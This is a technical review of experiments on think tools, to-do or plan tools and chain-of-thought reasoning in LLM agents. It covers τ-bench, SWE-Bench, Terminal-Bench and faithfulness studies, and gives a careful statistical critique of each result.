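A think tool has raised the success rate in some tests but not in others. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models did better at customer service and programming with the tool, and two researchers at Dartmouth College found that a puzzle-solving agent did worse when they took the tool away. But when a team led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison made five other models write a thought before every step, most of the scores fell. All three groups tested the think tool, so their results may not carry over to the more elaborate sequential thinking server.

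### A customer service benchmark and two measures of success

Much of the evidence comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for agents that deal with customers. The agent works for an online shop or an airline, with a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with only one correct outcome. At the end, software checks whether the database matches that outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the required information, so a thought earns no credit by itself.

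Inconsistent results are a problem if every customer gets only one attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

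pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five attempts. Of the ten possible pairs of attempts, three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. One pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90%. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

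Yao and colleagues also tried adding a "think" function to agents that called tools in the usual way. They wrote that it "did not boost performance", without giving figures, and suggested that most of the models had not been trained to reason that way. Written thoughts consistently helped when the agents had to write their actions as plain text instead of making tool calls, but the best models still did better with ordinary tool calls and no thoughts. Anthropic later took its think tool's definition from this benchmark and reported favorable results.

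### Anthropic's tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In March 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both sets of tasks. It tested the model with no tool, with extended thinking, and with the think tool. On the airline tasks, it also tested the think tool with a prompt explaining how to use it. A Japanese translation of the post, Anthropic's *"think" ツール* (2025), reproduces the results tables.

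| Arm | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^5 | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 33.2% | 10.0% | 78.3% | 58.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| Think tool and airline prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% | – | – |

The text of the post gives different airline figures from the table. It reports a success rate of 57.0% with the tool and the prompt and 37.0% with neither, a relative improvement of 54%. The relative improvement in the table is 76%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The table's figures are consistent with five attempts at each of the 50 tasks, but 250 attempts can't produce exactly 57.0% or 37.0%, so the text may describe a different set of runs. The choice of baseline matters most for the tool without the prompt, which gains 7.2 points over the table's baseline of 33.2% but 3.4 points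 over the text's 37.0%.

The tables also make it possible to estimate how much of each gain could be luck. If an agent solves a task with probability p, then pass^1 for that task is p and pass^2 is p². The difference, p − p², is the same as p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. Subtracting the average pass^2 from the average pass^1 therefore shows how much the results vary when the agent repeats the same tasks. For the airline, pass^2 was 25.4% with the tool alone and 20.6% without it, so the differences are 0.150 and 0.126. With 250 attempts in each arm, the 95% margin on the gain is

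1.96 × √((0.150 + 0.126)/250),

or about 6.5 points. The 7.2-point gain from the tool alone is barely larger. In retail, the same calculation for 575 attempts per arm gives a margin of 3.3 points, so the 2.9-point gain could easily be chance. These margins cover only repeated attempts at the same tasks. They would be wider for new tasks, especially for the airline, which has only 50.

Anthropic wrote that the tool's improvements lasted up to pass^5, which was true for the retail tasks, and for the airline tasks when Claude also had the prompt. But with the tool alone, Claude solved 5 of the 50 airline tasks on all five attempts, the same number as with no tool.

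Together, the tool and prompt raised the airline score by 25 points, which is far too much to be luck. But the prompt also gave Claude detailed instructions to use the tool after every tool result, before acting or replying, and to list the rules that applied, check for missing information and verify that the planned action followed the policy. It included two worked examples, one about cancelling a flight and the other about booking three tickets with two checked bags each. The second example calculated that regular members would pay $150 for the extra bags and listed how many cards and certificates a customer could use to pay.

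These examples repeated parts of the airline's policy and showed Claude how to apply them. This could have helped even without a think tool, but Anthropic did not test the prompt alone. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. A prompt that drew a model's attention to the right airline rules might therefore have a large effect.

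Anthropic also tested a think tool on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The average score was 1.6% higher in 30 "samples" with the tool than in 144 without it. The samples were almost certainly runs of the whole benchmark. Anthropic reported a gain of 1.47 standard deviations, which implies that scores typically varied by about 1.1 points, a plausible amount for whole runs. Results on single tasks, which an agent either passes or fails, would vary far more.

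With so many runs, this gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). It is small, about eight more bugs fixed out of 500 if the 1.6% means percentage points. The tool's description also included advice to think of several ways to fix a bug and choose the simplest and most effective. As with the airline prompt, Claude was not tested with the advice alone.

### Five models that had to think before every step

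Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested the tool on more models but changed the rules for using it. The models either had no think tool or had to use it before every step. The tests included the same retail and airline tasks, plus tasks from another benchmark in which an agent operates a phone for a user. Each model attempted every task three times. The table shows the success rates without the tool and then with compulsory thinking.

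| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% → 59.7% | 43.3% → 35.3% | 39.3% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% → 65.5% | 44.0% → 52.0% | 46.7% → 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% → 69.6% | 50.7% → 42.0% | 24.8% → 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0% → 63.5% | 50.0% → 49.3% | 41.5% → 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8% → 66.7% | 45.3% → 40.7% | 38.1% → 37.1% |
| Average change, in points | −4.4 | −2.8 | +0.8 |

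The success rate fell in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and so did pass^2. Some of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. By the calculation used above for Claude, the margin of error on the average change is about 2.3 points for retail and 3.6 points for the airline. The retail loss is therefore probably real, at least for these tasks and models, but the airline loss may not be.

Li and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for quick, intuitive thinking with one that asked for long, careful analysis. Neither success rates nor the length of the agents' replies to the customer rose consistently with the amount of thinking.

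Their explanation is that an agent can think privately about a problem without telling the customer what they need to know. In their main example, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the shop's system can only cancel whole orders. Without the tool, GPT-4o explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. When it was required to think, GPT-4o only asked the customer to confirm the cancellation and the reason for it, and the customer agreed.

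The example doesn't quite fit the explanation. In its thought, GPT-4o listed the orders and the details it needed to confirm, but didn't mention that the system could only cancel whole orders. The printed thought doesn't show that GPT-4o noticed the problem and kept quiet about it, and it may never have considered the rule.

Li and colleagues then tested whether missing information caused the failures. They collected 214 conversations in which GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 had failed with compulsory thinking, and matched each with a successful attempt at the same task without the tool. In each failed conversation, they found the last message in which the agent asked the customer for a decision before first changing the database. Another model rewrote that message, and the conversation continued from there. They tried four kinds of rewriting.

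| What the new message added | First database change now correct | Task now successful |
|---|---|---|
| More words, but no new information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| Information from the thoughts in the failed attempt | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Missing information from a successful attempt without the tool | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Information from the thoughts in a successful attempt with the tool | 16.4% | 25.6% |

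Giving customers the right information made the agent's next change to the database more likely to be correct. But passing on the agent's thoughts from the failed attempt worked no better than adding polite filler to the message. This suggests that those thoughts often didn't contain the information the customer needed, in which case the agent was failing to work out the information as well as failing to share it.

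The effect on final success was weaker. Padding alone turned 19% of the failures into successes, nearly as many as the missing information did. Part of that 19% could be the benefit of a second try, since the simulated customer's replies varied from run to run. No arm continued the conversation from the original message, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

The experiment also can't show whether a model uses its own notes, because the agent had already written its thoughts into its context and the rewriting changed what the customer knew.

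Li and colleagues included the comparison that Anthropic left out, though with a different prompt. They told agents, both with and without the tool, to disclose as much information as possible so that the customer would understand the state of the database and any changes to it. The figures below combine the retail and airline tasks.

| Model | No tool | No tool, with prompt | Compulsory thinking | Compulsory thinking, with prompt |
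|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 60.6% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.6% | 64.8% | 59.2% | 62.6% |

The prompt offset most of the harm from compulsory thinking. Both models still did best with the prompt and no tool, although the remaining gaps of two or three points could be chance. On just the airline tasks, GPT-4o did slightly better with the prompt and the tool (48.0%) than with the prompt alone (45.3%), a difference of only four attempts out of 150.

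Rewriting the tool's description helped less. Li and colleagues tried one version with instructions to reason about the next action and another with instructions to reason about what the user needed to know. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with the first and GPT-4o with the second, but both models still scored lower with either version than without the tool. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with a more capable simulated customer, played by GPT-5. Compulsory thinking still lowered GPT-4o's score, from 56.2% to 51.3%, so the original customer's limitations don't explain the loss.

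### Taking the tool away from a puzzle-solving agent

In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested whether think tools help by removing some of them from a system they had built. The system solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after the same unstated transformation, and the solver has to apply that transformation to a new grid.

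The system runs DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning turned off. Five copies of the model, the "explorers", study the examples and write reports on the patterns they find. Five more, the "definers", read the reports, and each writes a Python program to carry out the transformation. Software tests the programs on the example grids, treats those that predict the same answer as one, and submits the two most promising answers. Moghe and Chin count a puzzle as solved if either answer is exactly right and call this pass@2, although the pass@2 formula given earlier assumes two attempts picked at random.

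Explorers and definers could both choose to use a think tool. When Moghe and Chin removed it from the definers only, pass@2 fell from 57.50% (230 of 400 puzzles) to 51.75% (207 puzzles). The 95% interval for the change runs from −9.00 to −2.50 points. The cost fell by 32%, from about 25 to 17 cents per puzzle.

Each result comes from a single run, and the interval doesn't account for variation between runs, which Moghe and Chin informally estimate at about 2 points. A drop of 5.75 points is still hard to attribute to chance. Removing another feature, which let definers correct a program after seeing which examples it got wrong, lowered the score by only 0.75 points, with an interval that included zero.

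The think tool helped even though the definers could already write their reasoning in a field of the tool they used to submit a program. They may have benefited from writing more text, from having a scratchpad separate from their official output, or from both. Moghe and Chin say that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A filler arm would help to separate them.

The money saved by removing the definers' think tool could have paid for more definers or explorers. More definers probably wouldn't have made up for the drop in score, because in the full system each definer after the third added less than a point. Adding explorers helped more, with the score rising from at most 52.75% with two to 57.50% with five. Moghe and Chin didn't test whether a few more explorers could make up for removing the definers' think tool.

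A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that a model can benefit from a place to write that isn't a tool. Moghe and Chin asked the model to solve each puzzle in a single response, with no agents or tools. It solved 15.5% of the puzzles when the response could contain only the final grid, and 30.0% when it had to fill in a "reasoning" field first. The field raised the cost from 0.2 to 0.4 cents per puzzle. These figures are for one answer per puzzle, so they aren't directly comparable with the pass@2 results. The gain is also larger partly because the model had nowhere to work without the field. But a reasoning field needs no server and cost very little here, so it can be tried before a tool.

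### Tools that return new reasoning

Some tools with similar names do more than hold a note. In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) gave models four tools, for analyzing the question, recalling similar problems, checking the answer so far and backtracking. When a model calls one, a second copy of the same model writes a response to a specialized prompt, and the first copy gets back text that wasn't in its context before.

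One study tested four tools separately on 50 math problems, repeated 16 times, with four models. All 16 combinations of model and tool scored higher than the same model without tools, by 0.3 to 26.7 percentage points. On a set of 30 competition problems, GPT-4.1 solved 43.3% with the tools and 26.7% without them, a difference of five problems. However, the models with tools also had a long system prompt that encouraged careful reasoning and promised a million-dollar reward, and they were allowed to write code, while the baseline models were only asked to solve the problem. The results therefore support the combination of tools, prompt and code, but don't show how much of the gain came from the tools.

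*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate system of the same kind, with ten specialized prompts. The system makes 11 to 39 model calls per decision, so the paper compares it with two simpler methods that make the same number of calls. One takes a majority vote over many answers, and the other repeatedly asks the model to reconsider its answer. With a small model, the system beat both methods on four of six tasks from psychology experiments, and with a larger model it beat both on all six. There is better evidence here than in most of these studies that the gain came from more than extra computation.

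Javadov and colleagues then removed the specialized prompts one at a time to see which mattered. In half of the 20 combinations of prompt and model, removing the prompt raised the average score. The larger model chose the "logic" prompt in at least 85% of its steps on every task, yet removing that prompt raised its average more than removing any other. They conclude that all the prompts contributed overall, but their figures don't support this for each one, and a system can outperform its baseline even if several of its parts do nothing useful. The scores on some tasks also varied so much between runs that many of these changes may be noise.

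### Why do the results disagree?

**Compulsory thinking** is an obvious possible cause. In the arm without the prompt, Anthropic let Claude decide when to use the tool, and Moghe and Chin left the choice to their agents, while Li and colleagues required a thought at every step. Many steps in a service conversation, such as asking for an order number, need no thought. Anthropic found no benefit when the instructions were simple or the task needed only one tool call. Compulsory thinking could also do harm by using up the agent's actions. Yao and colleagues stopped each task after 30 actions by the agent, including tool calls. If Li and colleagues kept this limit and counted thoughts toward it, their agents had about half as many actions left for the task.

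But compulsion can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's airline prompt nearly made thinking compulsory by asking Claude to think before acting on any tool result, and it produced the largest gain. The original think function on τ-bench was apparently optional and didn't help. None of these studies compared optional and compulsory thinking in the same model, so the size of compulsion's effect is unknown.

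Differences between models may also affect the results. Yao and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 lacked the right training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had more of it. But GPT-5, which had more recent training, still lost 5 points in retail and 9 on the airline tasks when it had to think. GPT-4.1 lost 8 points in retail and gained 8 on the airline tasks, a difference that the model can't explain because it was the same in both. All of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently.

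The **type of task** only partly explains the results. Anthropic suggested that the think tool helped more on the airline tasks because the airline's policy is harder to follow. This fits Anthropic's own results and those for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 lost more on the airline tasks than on the retail tasks. Li and colleagues used the same two sets of tasks as Anthropic, so the tasks can't explain why Anthropic found gains while Li and colleagues found mostly losses.

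Compulsory thinking may do harm in **conversation with a user**, but conversation alone doesn't make a think tool harmful. The tool helped with puzzles and bug fixing, where there is no customer to inform, and the clearest losses came in retail conversations. This is what one would expect if private thinking gets in the way of telling people things. Li and colleagues' disclosure prompt also supports this idea, because it did more for agents that had to think than for those without the tool. But Claude did no worse with the tool when it had to talk to a simulated customer, and scores rose slightly on average in the phone tasks, which also involved a user.

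The evidence is strongest for prompting. On the airline tasks, adding the prompt raised Claude's score with the tool by 18 points, while the tool alone had raised it by at most 7. When GPT-4o was required to think, the one-sentence disclosure prompt raised its airline score by 13 points. Thoughts are probably more useful when the prompt specifies what they should cover, such as which rules apply and what information is missing. GPT-4o's thought about the garden hose mostly restated the customer's request, and Anthropic's prompt would have instructed it to list the relevant rules.

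The airline prompt might have worked nearly as well without the tool. If Claude had scored near 58% with the prompt alone, the tool would have added almost nothing. A score near 33% would mean that the instructions were of little use without the tool to carry them out.

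## Do written plans and stored records help coding agents?

Coding agents often have a tool for writing plans, either alongside or instead of one for writing thoughts. The most detailed test of such a tool is in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A weak model fixed nearly twice as many bugs when it had a plan. Three stronger models fixed slightly fewer bugs with a plan than without one, although the plan made two of them about 30% cheaper to run. The study also gave models a way to retrieve old records, but they hardly ever used it.

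### How a plan tool works

With a plan or to-do tool, an agent writes a list of steps and marks each one as pending, in progress or completed. An agent fixing a date error might list finding the function that reads dates, correcting it and running the tests. Like the sequential thinking server, the tool does none of this work. But thoughts accumulate in the context, each staying where the model wrote it, while a to-do list has a single current version. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a typical to-do tool. According to LangChain's *todoListMiddleware*, each call replaces the entire list.

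The best-known to-do tool was TodoWrite in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *Deep Agents*, a post on LangChain's blog, Chase (2025) called it "basically a no-op", an operation that does nothing, and said its purpose was to keep the agent on track. Chase still thought planning was one of four things that made agents like Claude Code good at long tasks, and included a copy of the tool in a free package for building similar agents.

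In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025), a co-founder of Manus, explains how a to-do list that performs no action might help an agent. Manus is a general-purpose agent that made about 50 tool calls in a typical task. After that many calls, the user's request is far back in the context, and models tend to make less use of text in the middle of a long context. Manus therefore kept its plan in a file called todo.md and rewrote the file as it completed each step, which put a fresh copy of the goals at the end of the context, close to where the model would write next. Ji gives no measurements of how much this helped.

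Software can also show the model its plan without waiting for the model to rewrite it. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) says that Claude often forgot what it had to do even with TodoWrite, so the developers added a reminder every five turns. Fan and colleagues showed the model its current plan before every turn.

### The same tasks with and without a plan

Fan and colleagues wrote their own agent software so that they could change one part of it at a time. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, as well as Mistral-Medium-3.5, on two benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified is a human-checked set of 500 bugs from the same family as the bug-fixing benchmark that Anthropic used. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 varied command-line tasks. Each model attempted each task once with planning and once without, with a limit of 300 steps per attempt.

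With planning on, the instructions required the model to write a plan first for any task of about three steps or more. It had to keep exactly one step in progress and resend the complete list whenever something changed. Before each turn, the software added the latest version to the model's input and kept old copies out of the history. Turning planning off removed the tool, the instructions and the repeated plan. The model could still plan in its own words, so the experiment measures the combined effect of those three things rather than the effect of planning in general.

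The table shows each result without the plan and then with it.

| Model | SWE-Bench success | SWE-Bench cost per task | Terminal-Bench success | Terminal-Bench cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
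| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

The only statistically significant change in success was the smallest model's gain on SWE-Bench, where it fixed 58 more bugs. On Terminal-Bench, it completed four more of the 89 tasks.

The losses among the stronger models are probably noise. The largest Nemotron model lost 2.0 points on SWE-Bench, but its score also rose from 65.2% to 67.4% when the only change was the offer of a retrieval tool, which it never called. The study still makes a large benefit for this model unlikely. The margin of error on its 2-point loss is about 6 points, even without accounting for both runs using the same tasks, and a gain as large as the smallest model's would fall well outside that margin.

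The savings are proportionally much larger for the two strongest models on SWE-Bench, at 30% and 32%. Fan and colleagues calculated costs from token counts, using a single input price for each model. Many providers charge less for input that a model has already processed (Ji gives a tenfold difference for Claude Sonnet), so the percentage saved on a real bill could differ.

### Why the plan helped only the weakest model

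To find out what the plan changed, Fan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, label the purpose of each turn on SWE-Bench, such as finding the relevant code, fixing it or testing the fix. Three people labeled the turns in a sample of runs from both benchmarks and agreed with about 94% of the model's labels. The figures below again give the result without the plan first, then with it.

| Model | Runs that ended without an edit | Median number of turns | Average number of tool calls |
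|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 68.6% → 27.8% | 5 → 40 | 10 → 55 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 15.6% → 24.4% | 27 → 33 | 46 → 66 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 1.4% → 2.4% | 108 → 74 | 130 → 98 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 2.0% → 1.2% | 68 → 53 | 75 → 58 |

In 58% of its runs without a plan, the smallest model stopped while it was still looking for the right code and had not tried to fix anything, compared with 10% of its runs with a plan.

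The plan doesn't seem to have improved the model's edits. Without it, the model edited the code in about 157 of 500 runs and fixed 68 bugs, or 43% of the runs with an edit. With the plan, it edited the code in about 361 runs and fixed 126 bugs, or 35%. The additional attempts probably included harder bugs, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the edits were worse. But the increase in attempts can explain the whole gain in bugs fixed.

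It is less clear why the plan kept the model working. The plan's content might have mattered, because a list with unfinished steps could make the model less likely to declare the task finished. Any message before each turn might have had the same effect, even a generic reminder that the bug wasn't fixed yet, and so might the instructions alone. Fan and colleagues removed all of these at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Replacing the plan with a generic reminder, or with a plan for a different bug, would test whether its content mattered.

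A plan also wasn't enough when the model had trouble with its other tools. In another experiment, the agents kept their plans but lost their tools for reading, searching and editing files, so they had to do everything by typing commands. The smallest model fixed only 10.2% of the bugs, and 75% of its runs ended without an edit. It often tried to call the missing tools.

The middle-sized Nemotron model stopped without making an edit more often when it had a plan, while the smallest did so less often. The middle-sized model's increase may be partly chance. With planning on and the same context length, its rate ranged from 16.6% to 24.4% depending on how the software shortened the history, and the low end is close to the 15.6% rate without a plan.

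The two strongest models nearly always edited the code, with or without a plan. Most of the turns they saved with the plan were checks after the edit, which Fan and colleagues call redundant. That is plausible, since success hardly changed, but a few of the checks may have been useful. By the judge's labels, the largest model found the right code but wrote a wrong fix in about 93 runs without the plan and 111 with it, so the extra checks may have caught some mistakes. However, other settings with the plan and a shortened history gave between 96 and 107 such failures, so this difference could easily be chance too.

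On Terminal-Bench, the plan lengthened some runs that would have stopped early and shortened some that would have run very long. The shortening effect was stronger for Mistral, whose costs fell by 40%, and for the middle-sized Nemotron model, whose costs fell by 26%. The largest Nemotron model's costs fell by only about 4%.

### Records that models could retrieve but rarely did

Fan and colleagues also tested ways to shorten the history when a run was close to outgrowing the context. One method replaced long, old tool outputs with a short placeholder, so the model had to reread the file or rerun the command to see an output again. A second version saved the original output and put an ID number in the placeholder, which the model could use to retrieve the full text with a tool called recall_event. Spence's variant of the sequential thinking server similarly has a tool for fetching old thoughts.

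Fan and colleagues counted calls to the recall_event tool in 64 settings, each a different combination of model, benchmark, context length and method of shortening the history. In 36 of them, the model never called it. Models used the tool most at the shortest context length, 32,000 tokens, where they averaged about one call for every two tasks. At 128,000 tokens, they averaged less than one call per hundred tasks.

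Having the tool didn't improve accuracy either. Fan and colleagues could compare the two versions in 32 cases. The version with retrieval did better in 15, worse in 14 and equally well in three, and its average score was 0.36 points lower. The smallest model used the tool most, making more than four calls per task on Terminal-Bench with the shortest context. It completed seven tasks there, compared with ten without retrieval.

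Working with a short context hurt the largest Nemotron model. When the software removed old outputs, the model fixed 51.4% of the bugs on SWE-Bench with the shortest context and 65.2% with the longest. Even when it could retrieve those outputs, it made no calls to do so in 500 tasks with the shortest context. The tool's description may have discouraged it, because it included the advice that the model could often "just re-read the file or re-run the command", which is usually good advice in programming.

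This is also why the result is weak evidence about notes. In this comparison, the software removed tool output, not the model's own writing. An agent can run a test again and get the same output, but if it loses a conclusion that it reached after twenty steps, it may have to repeat all twenty. Some of the 64 settings also replaced the oldest turns with a summary, and there recall_event could bring back the model's own words, but the counts don't show what the models retrieved. The study does show that these models seldom looked for old text when they had to ask for it. If that is also true of their notes, showing the notes again automatically would be safer than providing a tool to fetch them. Finding out would require a test in which the notes are the only record of a fact.

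### What developers have changed

The package that Chase wrote in 2025 no longer includes a to-do list by default. *Deep Agents v0.7* (Runkle, 2026) reports that LangChain tested three models with and without the list on independent tasks such as coding, on conversations with a simulated user, and on tasks with a very long context. The models did slightly better and cost less without it, but the announcement gives no figures for this comparison. Its figures for the new version as a whole don't isolate the effect of the to-do list, because LangChain had also removed the general instructions and shortened the tool descriptions.

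Runkle still recommends the list for less capable models, for long tasks with many steps, and for applications where users want to see the agent's progress. The results of Fan and colleagues support the first recommendation. They give less support to the second, because the largest model Fan and colleagues tested made about 100 tool calls per bug and didn't benefit from a plan. But fixing a bug is a single goal, however many steps it takes. An agent with ten separate things to deliver might be more likely to forget one, and SWE-Bench wouldn't reveal that. The third recommendation holds even if the list doesn't help the agent.

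LangChain's agents were cheaper to run without a list, while the strongest models in the other study were cheaper with a plan, possibly because the tasks differed. A plan can save money only if the agent would otherwise have wasted many turns, as the largest Nemotron model apparently did when it kept checking its fixes. In a short conversation there is little to save, and the tool's instructions still lengthen every request.

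Anthropic has replaced TodoWrite as well. Its developers reported that the reminders made newer Claude models stick to the list when they should have changed it after discovering a better approach. If they are right, the plan influenced what Claude did, sometimes harmfully, which would be an example of content dependence without a gain in success. Anthropic provides no logs or figures, though, so this is only its developers' impression. The replacement, called the Task tool, lets several agents share a list, record which tasks depend on others, and change or delete tasks.

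Claude Code now loads its Task tools only when Claude searches for them, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The company also removed more than 80% of the standing instructions it gives its newest models and measured no loss on its coding tests, but it doesn't report a separate test of the Task tools. It also observes that offering "pending", "in progress" and "completed" as the possible values for a step gives Claude a hint about how to use a to-do list, so a tool's fields can replace some of its instructions. This is relevant to any tool of this kind, including the sequential thinking server, which has nine fields.

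Manus also changed its practice. Ji said in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, recorded some months after the original post, that most of the advice still held. But *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Schmid, 2025), a summary that draws on the same webinar, reports that constantly rewriting todo.md had wasted about 30% of tokens in early versions. In the newer design, a separate planning agent writes the plan, and the software inserts it into the context only when the main agent needs it, so the main agent still sees the plan without having to rewrite it repeatedly.

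A list can save more than it costs to rewrite. The models that Fan and colleagues tested also had to resend their whole plan at every change, but the two strongest still cost less to run on both benchmarks.

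## Does the answer depend on what the notes say?

The answer often depends on what the notes say, more so on hard problems than on easy ones. Researchers test this by changing a model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Most of their experiments use reasoning that the model writes just before it answers, not thoughts it records with a tool. Both are the model's own words in its context, so the results probably apply to recorded thoughts at least partly.

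### The first experiments

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model reasoned about multiple-choice questions from eight sets. The researchers then cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, replaced all of it with dots, or paraphrased it. The table shows results for four of the sets. The last two columns are approximate averages over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

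| Questions | Correct without and with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% → 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% → 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% → 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% → 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science. More surprisingly, the reasoning changed many answers in logic but didn't make the model much more accurate. In text completion, the reasoning changed some answers and made the model less accurate.

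In one algebra question, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to work out what share of the whole population owns at least four, which is 7.2%. After the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model often picks the option closest to its result in such cases, but here the closest option was the correct answer.

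Dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the sets, so this model gained nothing from extra text alone. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference either, which suggests that the reasoning helped because of its meaning rather than its exact wording.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to benefit from dots placed before its answer. They trained a tiny model, with 34 million parameters, to tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The model had to add each digit position separately and ignore the tens. For example, 10, 73 and 27 add up to zero because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which counts as 0. On lists of 12 numbers, the model was right 100% of the time with dots. Without them it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as much training.

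The puzzle suits dots because its parts don't depend on one another. The model can add one pair of numbers at each dot, in parallel, and then check whether any third number completes a pair. When each step of a calculation needs the previous result, writing that result down lets the model start the next step from it with a fresh round of computation. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so with dots a chain of dependent steps still has to fit into a single round.

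Even on this puzzle, the model learned to use dots only when half of its training examples were worked solutions that broke the problem into independent sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than it did without dots.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) is the early study whose setup is closest to a think tool. Verma and colleagues tested ReAct agents, which alternate between thoughts and actions, in a text game about household chores. The prompt contained two solved examples with a thought before some of the actions. They replaced those thoughts with placebos, stock phrases that contained nothing about the task.

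Verma and colleagues found that the success rates of the three GPT models they tested changed by between −4 and +13 percentage points, and concluded that the content of the thoughts made little difference. But the success rate of Claude 3 Opus, the most successful of the four models with the original prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30.0%. With 60 tasks, the margin of error on that fall is about 17 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

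This study is also limited as evidence about notes, because Verma and colleagues changed the thoughts in the examples, not the ones the agent wrote during its own task. An agent that has seen placebo thoughts might still write useful ones, or it might copy the placebos. Either way, the experiment measures how much an agent depends on its examples. The agents depended on them heavily, and when both examples showed a different kind of chore, no model succeeded more than 7% of the time.

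### Filler on newer models

Recent large models can answer more accurately when given filler, even without special training. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 to answer without reasoning in words and placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. On short systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% correct and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points when it had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues also cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on questions with three linked facts from 18% to 34%.

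The filler dots mean nothing to a reader, but the model stores results specific to the problem at those positions. Brauer and colleagues copied the internal values from one question's dots into another's. On the systems of equations, this changed the model's answer 35% of the time, but the model gave the first question's answer in only 6% of cases.

A model can produce such filler itself. When Kimi K2.5 was shown examples of filler and told not to reason in words, it wrote the filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%. So a model could presumably fill the "thought" field of a think tool with dots and do better than if it answered immediately.

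This is a valid but limited objection to assuming that a note helps because of its content. The tests compared dots with an immediate answer, so they don't show that dots work as well as written steps. The benefit also varied by model and type of question. Qwen 3 480B gained 4 points on one kind of question and nothing on addition.

### Which sentences change the answer?

Some sentences in a chain of thought matter much more than others. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this by having a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model restart from each sentence 100 times. They compared the answers it reached when it kept the sentence with those it reached when it wrote one with a different meaning:

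importance of S = D(P(a | a different sentence in place of S) ‖ P(a | S)),

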